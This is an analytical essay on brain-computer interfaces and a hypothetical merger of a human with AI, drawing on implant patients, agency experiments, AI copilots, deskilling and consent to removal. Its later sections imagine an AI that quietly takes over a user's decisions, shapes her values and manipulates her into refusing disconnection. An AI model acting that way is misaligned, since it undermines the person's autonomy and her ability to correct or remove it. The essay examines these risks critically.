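Patient 6 identified with her device much more than the others did. She said it was "like an alien at first", but she grew used to it and kept it by her at night like a teddy bear. "It became me," she said, and "with this device I found myself". She slept better, worried less and could bake and take a bath safely.

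Patient 3 had the opposite experience. She'd had seizures since she was sixteen but had pretended they didn't exist, and she had never thought of herself as epileptic. Now the unit was "always beeping and always red". She felt she was sick all the time and had no control over what she was going to do, although the device only gave warnings. She became depressed. Gilbert and colleagues think the constant warnings clashed with her picture of herself. She had been depressed before, so the implant may have set off an existing tendency, and a single case can't show how much the implant and the tendency each contributed.

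According to Gilbert and colleagues, the device became an extension of Patient 6's self. Her words show that it felt that way to her. The feeling may have come mainly from what the warnings allowed her to do rather than from the electrodes, in which case an equally accurate wristband might have produced it too. The interviewers suspect that some of her new confidence reflected a distorted view of her abilities, since she said that nothing could stop her, but they could not check this because they had no independent measure of what she could do.

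These patients also show that a device feeling like part of a person is different from it being part of her mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense. The warnings were constantly available and easy to access for everyone in the trial, but Patient 4 did not act on them, so for that patient they fail the condition of automatic trust. Patients 3 and 6 both seem to have believed the warnings, which makes the device about an equally good candidate for extending either woman's mind, yet one of them welcomed it as herself and the other felt estranged by it.

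Gilbert and colleagues recommend preparing patients for changes in self-image. They also say researchers may reasonably turn away volunteers who already struggle to fit their illness into their self-image, because excluding them from an experimental trial doesn't deprive them of a treatment. Preparation is easy to justify, but the case for exclusion is weaker because it depends heavily on what happened to Patient 3.

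### When a movement feels like one's own

Interviews record how people feel about a device over months, while experiments can test what makes a single action feel like theirs. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with a man whose spinal injury had left him unable to move his hands. He had used a BCI for two years, with 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. A decoder worked out which of four movements he was attempting (opening the hand, closing it, extending the thumb or bending it). Electrodes on his forearm then stimulated the muscles, and his own hand made the movement.

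On half the trials, the researchers had the system produce the opposite of the movement the participant attempted, such as closing his hand when he tried to open it. After each trial, he said whether he had generated the movement and how confident he was. The researchers hid his arm under a screen showing a life-size virtual arm, so they could control what he saw separately from what he felt.

When only the virtual arm gave him information, he claimed 93.8% of the movements that matched his decoded intention and 5.2% of the opposite ones. When he had to rely on feeling his hand move, the figures were 97.5% and 8.8%. A third experiment combined the two kinds of feedback:

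| What he saw | What he felt | Said he generated it | Mean confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended movement | Intended movement | 100% | 84 |
| Opposite movement | Intended movement | 69% | 59 |
| Intended movement | Opposite movement | 52% | 55 |
| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 8% | 72 |

Feeling the right movement affected his answers more than seeing it did. But in the third row, where his real hand did the opposite of what he intended, he still said the movement was his on about half of the trials. He may have been answering about the virtual hand, since he was asked only about "the movement" and the two hands had just moved differently. His low confidence in the mixed cases fits this reading, but it also fits real uncertainty about what he had done.

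The results agree with a common explanation of agency, in which the brain predicts the outcome of an action and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. If the two match, the action feels like one's own. This comparison is usually reliable, because in ordinary life few things happen just as a person intends unless she makes them happen.

Before his hand moved, recordings from his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Once he felt it move, they came to reflect the movement his muscles had actually made, even when it was the opposite of what he intended, and the decoder became less accurate at identifying what he wanted. If something similar happened with thoughts, which nobody has tested, a recording of Marta's brain taken after the AI had acted might show what the AI did instead of what she had meant to do. Engineers who wanted evidence of her intention would have to record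 it before the AI acted.

Whether the man felt that a movement was his own also varied with the state of his brain just before it. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed the trials in which sight and touch conflicted. Even when the conflicting feedback was the same, a rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex tended to be at one point in its cycle before movements he claimed and at the opposite point before movements he disowned. The difference was greatest about a quarter of a second before the hand moved. The researchers found a related effect in recordings from the scalps of healthy people. These correlations don't establish that the rhythm produces the feeling.

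The same team measured agency less directly by having the man watch a rotating clock and report when his hand had moved. He placed all the movements too early, by a median of 498 milliseconds when he had started the movement himself and 384 milliseconds when the stimulator had moved his hand at random. A measure like this could be useful in a merger because it doesn't require a person to have an opinion about who acted, though it still depends on how the action seemed to them.

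People can also feel in control when they have no control at all. *Mine Works Better* describes experiments in which participants tried to trigger a movement by imagining it, while the system ignored their brain signals and reported success most of the time. They felt agency even when the apparent result was delayed by up to three seconds. In another experiment, participants controlled a robotic avatar, and their ratings of agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7 when the researchers added some sham successes to the real ones. This kind of inflated feedback helped people who had been doing badly, but real performance got worse among those who had been doing well.

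### Who authors an action that an AI helps to perform?

A sham success is pure deception, but an AI copilot can also improve the result of a real attempt by correcting it. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people feel less agency when the feedback differs from their decoded brain activity, unless the difference corrects a poorly controlled action.

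Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues reported a test of such a copilot in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Their BCI records brain activity from outside the skull, and an AI helps infer what the user wants to do and carry it out with a cursor or robotic arm (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). A neural network extracts features from the noisy signal. A Kalman filter then estimates the intended movement by combining each new measurement with a prediction from the previous ones. The decoder keeps adjusting as the person uses it.

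*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that with the copilot, healthy participants hit targets with the cursor 2.1 times as often and a paralysed participant hit them 3.9 times as often. The paralysed participant could not complete a block-moving task with the robotic arm without the copilot, but had a 93% success rate with it.

These figures measure what the person and the AI achieved together, not how much each contributed. Suppose there are eight boxes on a table and Marta wants the red one. Choosing one box out of eight takes three bits of information, because log₂ 8 = 3. Her brain signal is so noisy that the decoder can tell only that she wants one of the four boxes on the left, which is one bit. The AI infers the other two bits from her past choices, which were usually the red box, and the arm picks it up. She feels in control because the result matches her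 intention. But if she had wanted the blue box next to it, the arm would still have picked up the red one.

A better test of authorship is therefore whether the result would have changed if the person had wanted something else. Researchers could ask Marta to choose boxes she would normally avoid, and see whether the arm went to those or to her usual ones. The copilot study meets this standard fairly well. According to the abstract, as quoted in Special Education Today, the participant moved random blocks to random locations. If the copilot had no other clue to where each block should go, the choice must have come from the participant's brain, while the AI supplied much of the skill in carrying it out.

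Most people would be happy to share control in this way. A driver with power steering still decides where to go. The danger grows when an AI has to guess the person's goal, because it can ignore their unusual choices and still score very well on a test made up mostly of usual ones.

### Speech that a language model drafts

Speech is a harder case than moving blocks because choosing the words is a large part of speaking. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used a speech implant at home almost every day for nearly two years. Electrodes in his motor cortex record his attempts to speak, and a computer says the words in a voice that sounds like his own. According to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, he has produced nearly two million words in over 3,800 hours, averaging 56 words a minute, and the implant was 99% accurate in controlled tests.

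As in other speech decoders, a language model helps work out what he is trying to say. Live Science's *AI and brain implant enables ALS patient to easily converse with family* explains that the model helps choose among 100 candidate sentences based on the speech sounds he attempted. This limits its ability to add ideas that aren't his.

Harrell's account fits neither of the extremes in the epilepsy trial. He needs his wife to plug him in each morning and spends about five minutes on calibration. He then answers email, attends meetings and talks to his seven-year-old daughter. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, coauthored with Card, he writes that he cannot fathom his life without the device, but also that describing his routine is "a little boring". He talks about the device as a product he would like to improve, for instance by making it wireless and portable. A person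 can evidently depend on an implant for almost everything he says without regarding it as part of himself or as an intruder.

Brad Smith, a Neuralink user with ALS, has used chatbots such as Grok to suggest what to say. A synthetic copy of his old voice then reads the words aloud. When a friend wanted ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked a suggested reply recommending a bouquet of carrots. "What a creative and funny idea," he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted by Futurism.

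Smith chose the joke but did not think of it. If the chatbot offered four replies, his choice contributed at most two bits of information, and the rest of the reply's content came from the chatbot. The reply could still be authentic, since politicians deliver lines written by speechwriters and people choose birthday cards for the verse inside. Smith also knew where the idea had come from and said so. His friend could not have told from the voice alone, because a joke from Smith and one from the chatbot would have been spoken in the same voice.

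A decoder whose language model outweighed the brain signal would fall between Harrell's decoder and Smith's chatbot. The user can catch a wrong word on a screen, but he may find it harder to object to a fluent sentence that is close to what he meant and better than he would have managed, especially if composing his own takes much longer. Harrell and his wife, Levana Saxon, argue that any such system should keep the user in control, according to *Casey Harrell*, a page about him by the device's maker, Blackrock Neurotech.

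Smith reads a list of options before he picks one, so for a moment the words are clearly not yet his, but Marta would lose that moment.

### Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

None of these devices changes brain activity directly; the stimulator in the agency experiments acted on the man's forearm. Deep brain stimulation does change brain activity directly, so it should be the best available guide to how such changes affect a person's sense of self. Some patients report that they no longer feel like themselves after the operation, and ethicists have often treated such reports as evidence that stimulation changes personality.

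*I miss being me*, an interview study of 17 patients with deep brain stimulators, takes its title from one of those reports. As Gilbert and colleagues summarise it in their epilepsy paper, patients who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves after it. This counts against the view that the current alone causes the estrangement.

Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen later argued that the evidence for personality change is limited and that the ethical debate had gone beyond what it supported. Their caution is reasonable, because the patients' illness may itself alter mood and behaviour, and doctors often change their medication after surgery. Someone whose tremor has gone may also become bolder or quarrel with a spouse who is used to caring for them. In that case, the stimulation would have changed their character only indirectly,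 by changing their circumstances. According to the earlier epilepsy paper, the cause of such changes is hard to isolate, and no study should claim to predict a change in personality from the implant alone.

Interviews could also miss real changes. The epilepsy paper acknowledges that a patient may become estranged from an earlier self without perceiving it. Relatives might notice, but they have their own reasons to prefer the old self or the new one. To show that stimulation changes personality, researchers would need measurements from before surgery, reports from people who know the patient, and a comparison with similar patients who had no stimulation. They could also test whether a trait comes and goes with the current when the patient doesn't know if it is on.

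As the critics say, nobody has shown that stimulation usually causes lasting personality change. The patients' distress is still real, and doctors should warn people about it whatever its cause. The evidence is also of limited use in Marta's case, because deep brain stimulation, like a stimulant drug, cannot give anyone a specific opinion.

### A merger simulated inside a language model

Nobody can yet write specific content into a human brain, so *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, uses a large language model in place of the person. A second system, the AI-Symbiont, reads and changes the model's internal activity while the model works on a task.

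The method takes advantage of the fact that a language model represents information as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers run the model on two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as careful and careless reasoning, and subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other. The result is a direction, v, that roughly corresponds to the difference. While the model is working, they can then push its activations along that direction:

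h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation and α sets the strength and sign of the push. This is called activation steering. In the simulation, steering towards what the task required could improve the model's performance, which the researchers call augmentation. Steering in the wrong direction made it worse, which they call amputation. The losses from bad steering were larger than the gains from good steering, and they suggest that the risks of misaligned stimulation in a brain may likewise exceed its benefits.

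This asymmetry is plausible and unsurprising. Training has already adjusted a language model to do well, so most changes to its usual activity are likely to do harm. Learning has presumably tuned brains too, so the same warning may apply to them. The sizes of the effects don't carry over to brains, because they depend on the model, the task and how strongly the researchers change the activity.

Engineers can use a simulation like this to see how a system that can both read and write might go wrong, and to compare safeguards without endangering anyone. It cannot show whether steering feels like an intrusion, because even if the model described itself as estranged, nobody knows whether it would be experiencing anything. Researchers can also read and change every activation in the model, which they cannot do in a brain, and the model does not rewire itself in response to the steering as Marta's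 brain would.

### From patients to a merger with powerful AI

Research on how implants affect people's sense of themselves has moved slowly. In 2017, Gilbert and colleagues called the effect of BCIs on patients' sense of control "uncharted territory". Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, including Gilbert, used the same words in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025). The most detailed experiments on agency involved one highly trained man, and the most striking interviews were with two women.

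Illness also affects how people judge a device. Patient 6 compared hers with a life of unpredictable seizures, and Harrell compares his with being unable to talk to his daughter. Marta would compare hers with being a competent architect. *Qualitative assessment of patients’ attitudes and expectations toward BCIs* (Schicktanz, Amelung and Rieger, 2015) reports interviews with ten people, nine with disabilities and one who had cared for her father, after they watched a video of a woman feeding herself with a brain-controlled arm. Those whose disabilities did not require constant help tended to be more sceptical. None of the ten had used a BCI, so the interviews show only what they expected, but they suggest that healthy people would find it harder to accept a device as part of themselves. People who volunteered for a merger, however, would probably be unusually keen.

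The agency experiments probably carry over better than the interviews, because they concern a mechanism that healthy people share. If an action feels like one's own when its result matches what one expected, then the better an AI becomes at predicting Marta, the more its actions will feel like hers. She could notice a clumsy implant by its mistakes, but a very capable one could take over more and more of her decisions while her sense of agency stayed the same or even grew. This extrapolates from hand movements to thoughts, which may well differ. But if they do, Marta could be worse off than the man in the experiment, who could at least feel his hand closing when he had tried to open it.

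## Whether the brain and the person recover after disconnection

If Marta began to suspect that the AI was making her decisions, she could ask her doctors to switch it off. The signals would stop at once, but her brain, abilities and values might take much longer to return to baseline, or might never return. Nobody has had a deep merger, so the evidence comes from patients who gave up simpler implants, monkeys with artificial connections in their brains, volunteers with an extra robotic thumb, and doctors who use AI at work.

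### Taking the device out

Switching an implant off is easy, but removing it takes another operation. The Australian epilepsy trial shows that surgeons can remove an implant after long use. Wires ran from the implant's surface electrodes through the neck to a unit below the collarbone. According to the Star-Telegram, the battery lasted only three years, and the implants had to be removed when the company ran out of money.

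Electrodes that go into the brain do more damage. Each one cuts through tissue on its way in, and over the following weeks the brain surrounds it with scar-forming cells. Some nearby neurons die. Removing the electrode doesn't bring them back and may injure the tissue again.

*Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin et al., 2023) reports on 14 people who had penetrating electrodes for a combined 12,203 days. None developed an infection inside the skull or a complication that forced surgeons to remove the device. This is reassuring about living with a small implant, but it provides little evidence about the state of the brain after removal. Marta's implant would also have to reach far more of her brain. If damage grows in proportion to the number of electrodes, an implant with a million electrodes would do about a thousand times as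 much damage as one with 1,024.

People might also want a new implant after giving up an old one. Cochlear implants provide the longest record of replacement, going back decades. Most recipients understand speech about as well with the new device as with the old one. But those electrodes sit in the inner ear, so the results may not apply to replacing electrodes that have scarred the cortex.

A gene-based interface could be harder to undo than any electrode. In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, usually with a harmless virus, and then use light to make those neurons fire. In *Targeted cortical reorganization using optogenetics in non-human primates*, Yazdan-Shahmorad, Silversmith and colleagues used such an interface in two macaques to stimulate neurons across the brain areas for touch and movement while electrodes recorded the response. Switching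 off the light stops the stimulation, but the gene stays in the cells. Neurons rarely divide or get replaced, so they could keep making the protein for years, and doctors have no established way to remove the gene.

Merge Labs says it wants to connect with neurons through molecules. A connection made with drugs that the body clears in a few days could be easier to reverse than one made with an electrode, but proteins that the brain made from an added gene might be impossible to remove. The company's promise to keep implants out of brain tissue doesn't rule out either kind of molecule.

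### What "reversible" means for a brain

Two studies of monkeys measured different things, so both results can be true even though they seem to give opposite answers about whether a brain goes back to normal. *Reversible large-scale modification of cortical networks during neuroprosthetic control* (Ganguly, Wallis and Carmena, 2011) found that changes during BCI use coexisted with the monkeys' normal control of their arms. *Long-term motor cortex plasticity induced by an electronic neural implant* (Jackson, Mavoori and Fetz, 2006) found changes that outlasted an artificial connection by days.

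Ganguly and his colleagues recorded many neurons in the motor cortex but let only some of them control the device. They called these the direct neurons, and the ones that had no effect on the device the indirect neurons. A standard way to describe how a motor neuron responds to movement is

firing rate = b + m cos(θ − θ₀)

where θ is the direction of movement, θ₀ is the direction for which the neuron fires most, b is its average rate, and m is how strongly its firing depends on direction. As the monkeys became good at using the BCI, θ₀ changed in both groups of neurons. The value of m fell in the indirect neurons relative to the direct ones, as if the brain had turned down the neurons that made no difference.

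These changes stayed much the same from day to day, but m returned to about its earlier level when the monkeys went back to using their arms. allenyin (2015), in a blog post named after the paper, describes this part of the experiment as arm control, then BCI control, then arm control again.

"Reversible" here means that the brain could switch between two ways of working, not that it returned to its state before the training. Similarly, a woman who learns Spanish can go back to speaking English without unlearning Spanish. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, had already found that the pattern of activity for controlling a device becomes stable, easy to recall and resistant to interference.

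This is still good news for BCI users, because it suggests that the new skill did not overwrite the old one. The brain can also adjust when a connection changes. In *Bypassing stroke-damaged neural pathways via a neural interface induces targeted cortical adaptation*, researchers connected a site in the cortex to the hand muscles of monkeys paralysed by a stroke. Activity gradually concentrated around that site. When the researchers moved the connection to a different site, the brain appeared to reset and adapt to the new one. Neither experiment shows what happens after the device is removed entirely.

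Jackson and his colleagues gave two macaques a small electronic circuit, called a Neurochip, that linked two sites in the wrist area of the motor cortex. Whenever a neuron fired at the first site, the chip sent a weak pulse of current to the second, usually within 5 milliseconds. The chip ran day and night, and the monkeys could move freely around their cages.

The researchers stimulated each site before and after the period of artificial connection and measured which way the wrist pushed. In one session, stimulating the first site at first bent the wrist inwards. After two days of the connection, it also activated a muscle that only the second site had activated before. By then the chip had delivered roughly two million pulses, assuming day and night were equally long.

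Over 17 sessions, the direction of the push from the first site shifted towards that of the second by an average of 38 degrees. Neighbouring sites that the chip had not connected changed by about 2 degrees, no more than chance would explain. In some sessions the change lasted more than a week after the connection ended, and in one it wore off after six to eight days.

The chip probably strengthened the natural pathways between the two sites by making the second active just after the first, since connections between neurons get stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. Delays of up to 50 milliseconds between the spike and the pulse produced a change, but longer delays did not, even though the chip delivered pulses in the same pattern.

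*Targeted cortical reorganization using optogenetics in non-human primates* refers to later experiments in which stimulation at fixed times, not triggered by the animal's own neurons, had similar effects, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one laboratory's chip.

The two results may differ partly because Ganguly's device only recorded brain activity, while Jackson's also stimulated the brain. The studies also measured different things. Ganguly and his colleagues looked at how neurons behaved when the monkeys chose to move, while Jackson and his colleagues looked at what happened when external current activated the cortex. Jackson's team noticed no disruption of the monkeys' own movements while the chip was running. A monkey might therefore use its arm well even though the underlying connections have changed, and researchers who only watched it reach would conclude that it had recovered.

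The link most likely to extend Marta's consciousness is also the one most likely to change her brain lastingly. Looking up a building rule in a data centre would probably take longer than 50 milliseconds, so it might not strengthen connections in the way the Neurochip did, though she would still learn from using it. A circuit that exchanged signals with her cortex every few milliseconds would meet the timing condition all day. Jackson's sessions lasted four days at most, and nobody knows what ten years of connection would do.

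Even a few days of using a device that never touches the brain can change the brain. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021) trained volunteers to use a robotic "Third Thumb" strapped to the right hand. The volunteers moved it by pressing down with their big toes, and learned to do things with one hand that normally take two. A control group wore a thumb that didn't move.

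Before and after the training, participants lay in a brain scanner without the device and moved their own fingers one at a time. After the training, the brain activity patterns for the right-hand fingers were less distinct from one another, while those for the left hand had not changed in this way. A computer simulation suggested that either helpful or harmful changes in the brain could have produced this result. Tests of the hand found no clear harm. Participants judged touch as they had before, and the groups did not differ significantly in a test of whether other fingers pressed down involuntarily.

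According to University College London, where the researchers worked, some participants were scanned again a week later, and the changes had subsided. This is the best evidence in this report of a human brain moving back towards baseline after people stop using a device, but the participants had used it for only five days.

| Study | Subjects | Length of use | Measure | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
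| Ganguly and colleagues | Macaques | Sessions over several days | How neurons' firing depended on direction | Return to arm control, with the electrodes still in place |
| Jackson and colleagues | Two macaques, 17 sessions | 1 to 4 days without a break | Wrist force when researchers stimulated the cortex | One day overall; more than a week in some sessions |
| Kieliba and colleagues | 20 trained people and 11 controls | Five days, about three hours a day | Brain activity when moving each finger | Soon after training; a week later for some |

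Longer use could affect abilities that nobody thought to test. *Changes in cortical network connectivity with long-term brain-machine interface exposure* describes a monkey with an amputated arm who learned to control a BCI with the side of the brain that controlled her remaining arm. The network on that side first lost connections and then formed a dense new set. The researchers speculate that this may have subtly affected how she moved her remaining arm, but they had not tracked its movements. To find out whether a merger has impaired abilities that the device is not supposed to affect, researchers would need to measure those abilities before implanting it.

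### Losing a skill that the AI performs

Marta could also lose abilities without any damage to her brain. If the AI always supplies the building rules, she gets no practice at remembering them. Doctors who use AI to examine patients may already face this problem.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the video and mark suspicious areas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

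The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. If patients in the two periods were equally likely to have adenomas, then in about six of every hundred patients the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found.

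The AI may have made the doctors worse at finding adenomas, but this study can't establish that. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the result. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier and more tired.

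When the doctors in the study did use AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still lower than the rate they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Since the AI was supposed to help, this result raises the serious possibility that something other than lost skill lowered the detection rate in both groups. Lost skill could also explain part of the lower rate with AI, if the doctors had come to rely on the system and were searching less carefully themselves. The study can't separate these explanations.

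To find out, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided on the same set of videos. To measure recovery, they would also have to take the AI away for several months and test everyone again. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, so the study did not measure recovery. Experienced doctors might regain their skill after a few weeks of practice, because people often relearn things faster than they first learned them.

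Marta would be worse off in one way than a colonoscopist who misses an adenoma, because the colonoscopist has at least been looking at the screen. If answers reach Marta before she starts trying to remember, she may not practise recall at all. People who got their implants young might never have developed that skill, in which case they would have no earlier ability to regain.

### A score of 88

Suppose Marta takes a test of professional ability before the operation and scores 100. With the AI connected, she scores 140. Ten years later her doctors disconnect it, and she scores 88.

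gain while linked = 140 − 100 = 40

loss on disconnection = 140 − 88 = 52

difference from baseline = 88 − 100 = −12

Marta lost 52 points when she was disconnected, which left her at 88. If disconnection had removed only the enhancement, she would have lost 40 points and scored 100. She is now a worse architect than she was before she signed the contract, yet the company would still satisfy a contract that promised to "remove all added capabilities", because the whole enhancement has gone.

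Her score does not reveal why she is 12 points down. She may have forgotten rules that she no longer practised, the surgery may have injured her brain, or she may simply be upset. She is also ten years older. Suppose similar architects who never had an implant fell from 100 to 97 over the same period. The best estimate of what the link did to her score is then

(88 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −9

If the other architects had instead improved to 106 through experience, the estimate would be −18 and would include both the skill Marta lost and the skill she never acquired. Comparing her only with her own baseline would miss the latter.

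She should also take the test more than once. A bad day could lower her score by several points, and having seen the questions before could raise it. A score of 88 in the first week might come at the start of a recovery or a decline, and only repeated tests could show which.

Even a return to 100 would not show that Marta had fully recovered. For example, half the marks might be for remembering rules and half for designing buildings, and Marta might originally have scored 50 on each part. If she scores 38 for rules and 62 for design a year after disconnection, her total is 100 again only because something she learned during the merger has improved her design score. She still remembers about a quarter fewer rules than before.

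The test also leaves out most of what she might care about. She could score exactly 50 on both parts while her brain used different pathways, as the monkeys with the Neurochip might have. She could still recommend the supplier whose staircases the AI had taught her to like. She might get every question right and still feel that she was no longer quite herself. Reweighting the marks would not fix this, because a high score for memory does not compensate for a value that somebody else put in her mind.

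### The patient who wanted to keep her implant

Rita Leggett was 49 and had lived with epilepsy since birth when she joined the Australian seizure-prediction trial. She was Patient 14 of the 15 people who received the device, which the Seattle company NeuroVista had developed, according to the magazine profile *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* She appears to be the woman who said of her implant in the 2017 interviews that "it became me".

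The device worked, but investors were uneasy about putting computers inside people's skulls, and the company ended the trial for lack of money. Leggett tried to buy her implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. "I would’ve done anything to keep it," she told researchers, according to the Star-Telegram. She was the last participant to have her implant surgically removed.

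*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes a participant in the trial, drawing on interviews over six years. With the implant, she felt more capable of acting and more continuous as a person. After its removal, she described lasting trauma and a break in her sense of herself as someone who could act. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook believe this is the first reported clinical case of its kind. Zhao and Lin, who discuss the same case, quote her as saying that she had lost a part of herself "that could never be replaced".

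By some measures, removing the implant put her back where she started, with no more warning of her seizures than she'd had before the trial. But she had built a more confident life around the warnings and still knew what it was like to have them, so she now felt their loss as well as facing the old danger.

The case is strong evidence that removing an implant can seriously harm someone, even if the implant only reads the brain. It can't show how often this happens, because it concerns one woman, who had identified unusually closely with her device. It is also hard to tell how much she grieved for a part of herself and how much for the safety the device gave her.

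In slides from a presentation by Gilbert, another BCI user compares explantation to the trauma of a spinal cord injury, because "if you really do identify with the device it become a part of you". This user had lived through such an injury, so the comparison should be taken seriously. But the user says the experience "would be" similar, which suggests they were predicting how losing the device would feel rather than remembering it.

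Leggett's case also suggests that a merger may not be safe just because people can leave it. A person who feels estranged by an implant may be glad to have it removed, but the more successfully a device becomes part of someone's life, the more its removal may harm her. Even if surgeons could restore Marta's brain to its earlier state, the operation could be the worst thing that ever happened to her if she loved her implant.

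### Memories and values from the merged years

Ten years of merged life would leave Marta with memories and values she did not have at baseline. Returning her fully to baseline would mean removing them. Unlike a device, a memory has no clear physical boundary that would let surgeons remove it. The brain stores each memory by changing the strength of connections among many neurons, and those neurons also take part in other memories, so weakening the connections behind one memory could damage others.

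Doctors would first have to find the thoughts that came from the AI, and Marta could not point them out unless the designers had marked them. Even a perfect log of the AI's signals would show only what it had sent, not how she had interpreted it since.

Suppose the AI gave an architect the idea that stairs should be wide enough for neighbours to stop and talk. She designed a block of flats around it, defended it to a sceptical client and became friends with a couple who met on the stairs. If doctors erased the original idea, she would still remember the argument with the client but not what she had been arguing for. To make her memories consistent again, they would also have to erase her memories of the argument, then of the building and perhaps of the friendship.

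Values are even harder to separate. A value affects what a person notices, whom she spends time with and what she regrets. Marta may have come to care about neighbours partly because of the AI, partly because of the couple and partly because she was getting older. The value doesn't divide into a separate part for each cause, so doctors couldn't remove just the part that came from the AI.

Erasing memories or values would also require writing to her brain, far more precisely than anyone can today. That would expose her to the same harm it was meant to repair. If it was wrong for an AI to change her tastes without her understanding, her consent to the repair would have to be unusually well informed. She might also refuse, like the woman with Parkinson's disease who liked who she had become under deep brain stimulation.

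Restoring the Marta of ten years ago would strengthen the direct psychological links to that earlier woman by cutting the links to the patient who agreed to the operation. If Parfit is right about how much such links matter, the patient would also be giving up much of what she cares about in her own future.

There is also no good reason to want an exact return. People change over ten years anyway, and Marta would not want to lose everything she learned in that time just because she was connected to an AI while she learned it. A more sensible target is the person she would have become without the link. Other architects' test scores can show roughly how hers would have changed, but nobody can observe who she would have become.

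Correction is a more modest aim than removal. If a stair width was wrong, someone can tell Marta the right one. If her liking for a supplier came from the AI, someone can show her the records and let her compare other staircases. She would still remember having held the belief or preference, and she would know where it came from. That knowledge might be enough to free her from a false belief, but it might do less for a preference, because she could learn exactly how the AI had given it to her and still like the supplier's staircases.

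## Who can decide to disconnect

Even if surgeons could remove Marta's implant safely, someone would have to decide that they should, and normally that would be Marta. But after ten years with the AI, she would be judging it with tastes and beliefs the AI had helped to form. She might never ask to disconnect, either because the link was good for her or because it had stopped her from seeing that it wasn't. Rival architects, the company that runs the AI and the government could also make it harder for her to disconnect, or force her to disconnect.

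### Consent that goes out of date

Researchers who test implants often ask volunteers to agree beforehand that surgeons will remove the device when the trial ends. Zhao and Lin argue that this agreement can lose its authority. A volunteer's consent may be perfectly valid on the day she signs, but it may not settle whether surgeons should remove the implant five years later. They give three conditions for this problem:

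1. When she signs, she cannot know what it will be like to live with the device, depend on it and lose it.
2. Living with the device changes her, so that her preferences, values or sense of who she is now differ in ways that matter morally.
3. Removing it would harm her in a way that she could not have fully appreciated when she signed.

Serious illness and childbirth also change people in ways they can't foresee, and Zhao and Lin accept that such a change does not by itself cancel earlier consent. They think implants can be different because a device that was only medical equipment when the patient consented may since have become part of how she acts. They quote Nicole, a BCI user who at first said "I move the robotic arm" and later "I moved my arm".

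Zhao and Lin write that the "I" who agrees to the device is not identical to the "I" who must give it up. They mean only that the two differ in ways that matter ethically. Their argument doesn't require the person who agreed to have ceased to exist.

They want researchers to ask for consent again when, for example, the user has learned to control the device reliably, she says it has changed her life, or the trial is about to end. They also want researchers to treat leaving a study and having the implant removed as separate decisions. An ethics panel would ask whether the user depends on the device or identifies with it, whether she can safely keep it, what she now wants, and whether anyone can maintain it. If she wants to keep it and this is safe and practical, the panel should normally let her.

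This is a good approach for a paralysed person with a robotic arm, and it might have spared the epilepsy patient who felt she had lost part of herself. It works less well for Marta. The panel would look for signs such as a feeling that the device is "part of me" and distress at the thought of losing it, but an AI that had manipulated her into keeping it would produce the same signs. Zhao and Lin ask the panel to check for coercion and undue influence, but they offer no test for influence by the device itself. They had less reason to need one because a robotic arm cannot persuade its user to keep it.

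### Whose judgement should count?

Suppose Marta says the merger has made her a better person. She used to care mainly about how her buildings looked, and now she cares about the people who live in them. Records show that the AI encouraged this change. Her doctors could follow what she says now, follow instructions she left before the operation, or ask her to decide while the AI is disconnected.

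The usual rule in medicine is to follow a competent patient's current wishes. As Zhao and Lin point out, doctors don't generally hold her to an earlier directive after she has changed her mind. This rule also allows for moral progress, since a woman who gave up a prejudice at thirty shouldn't need permission from the person she was at twenty. But Marta would also say she had made progress if the AI had simply taught her to approve of whatever it did to her.

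Tests of competence would not reveal the difference. Richter's *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) distinguishes operational, strategic and moral autonomy. In one example, somebody brainwashes a good person into doing something bad. She still acts intentionally and can plan, so she has operational and strategic autonomy, but most people would not hold her morally responsible. Marta could likewise understand every option and plan her future carefully, even though the AI had given her the value that made her want to keep the AI.

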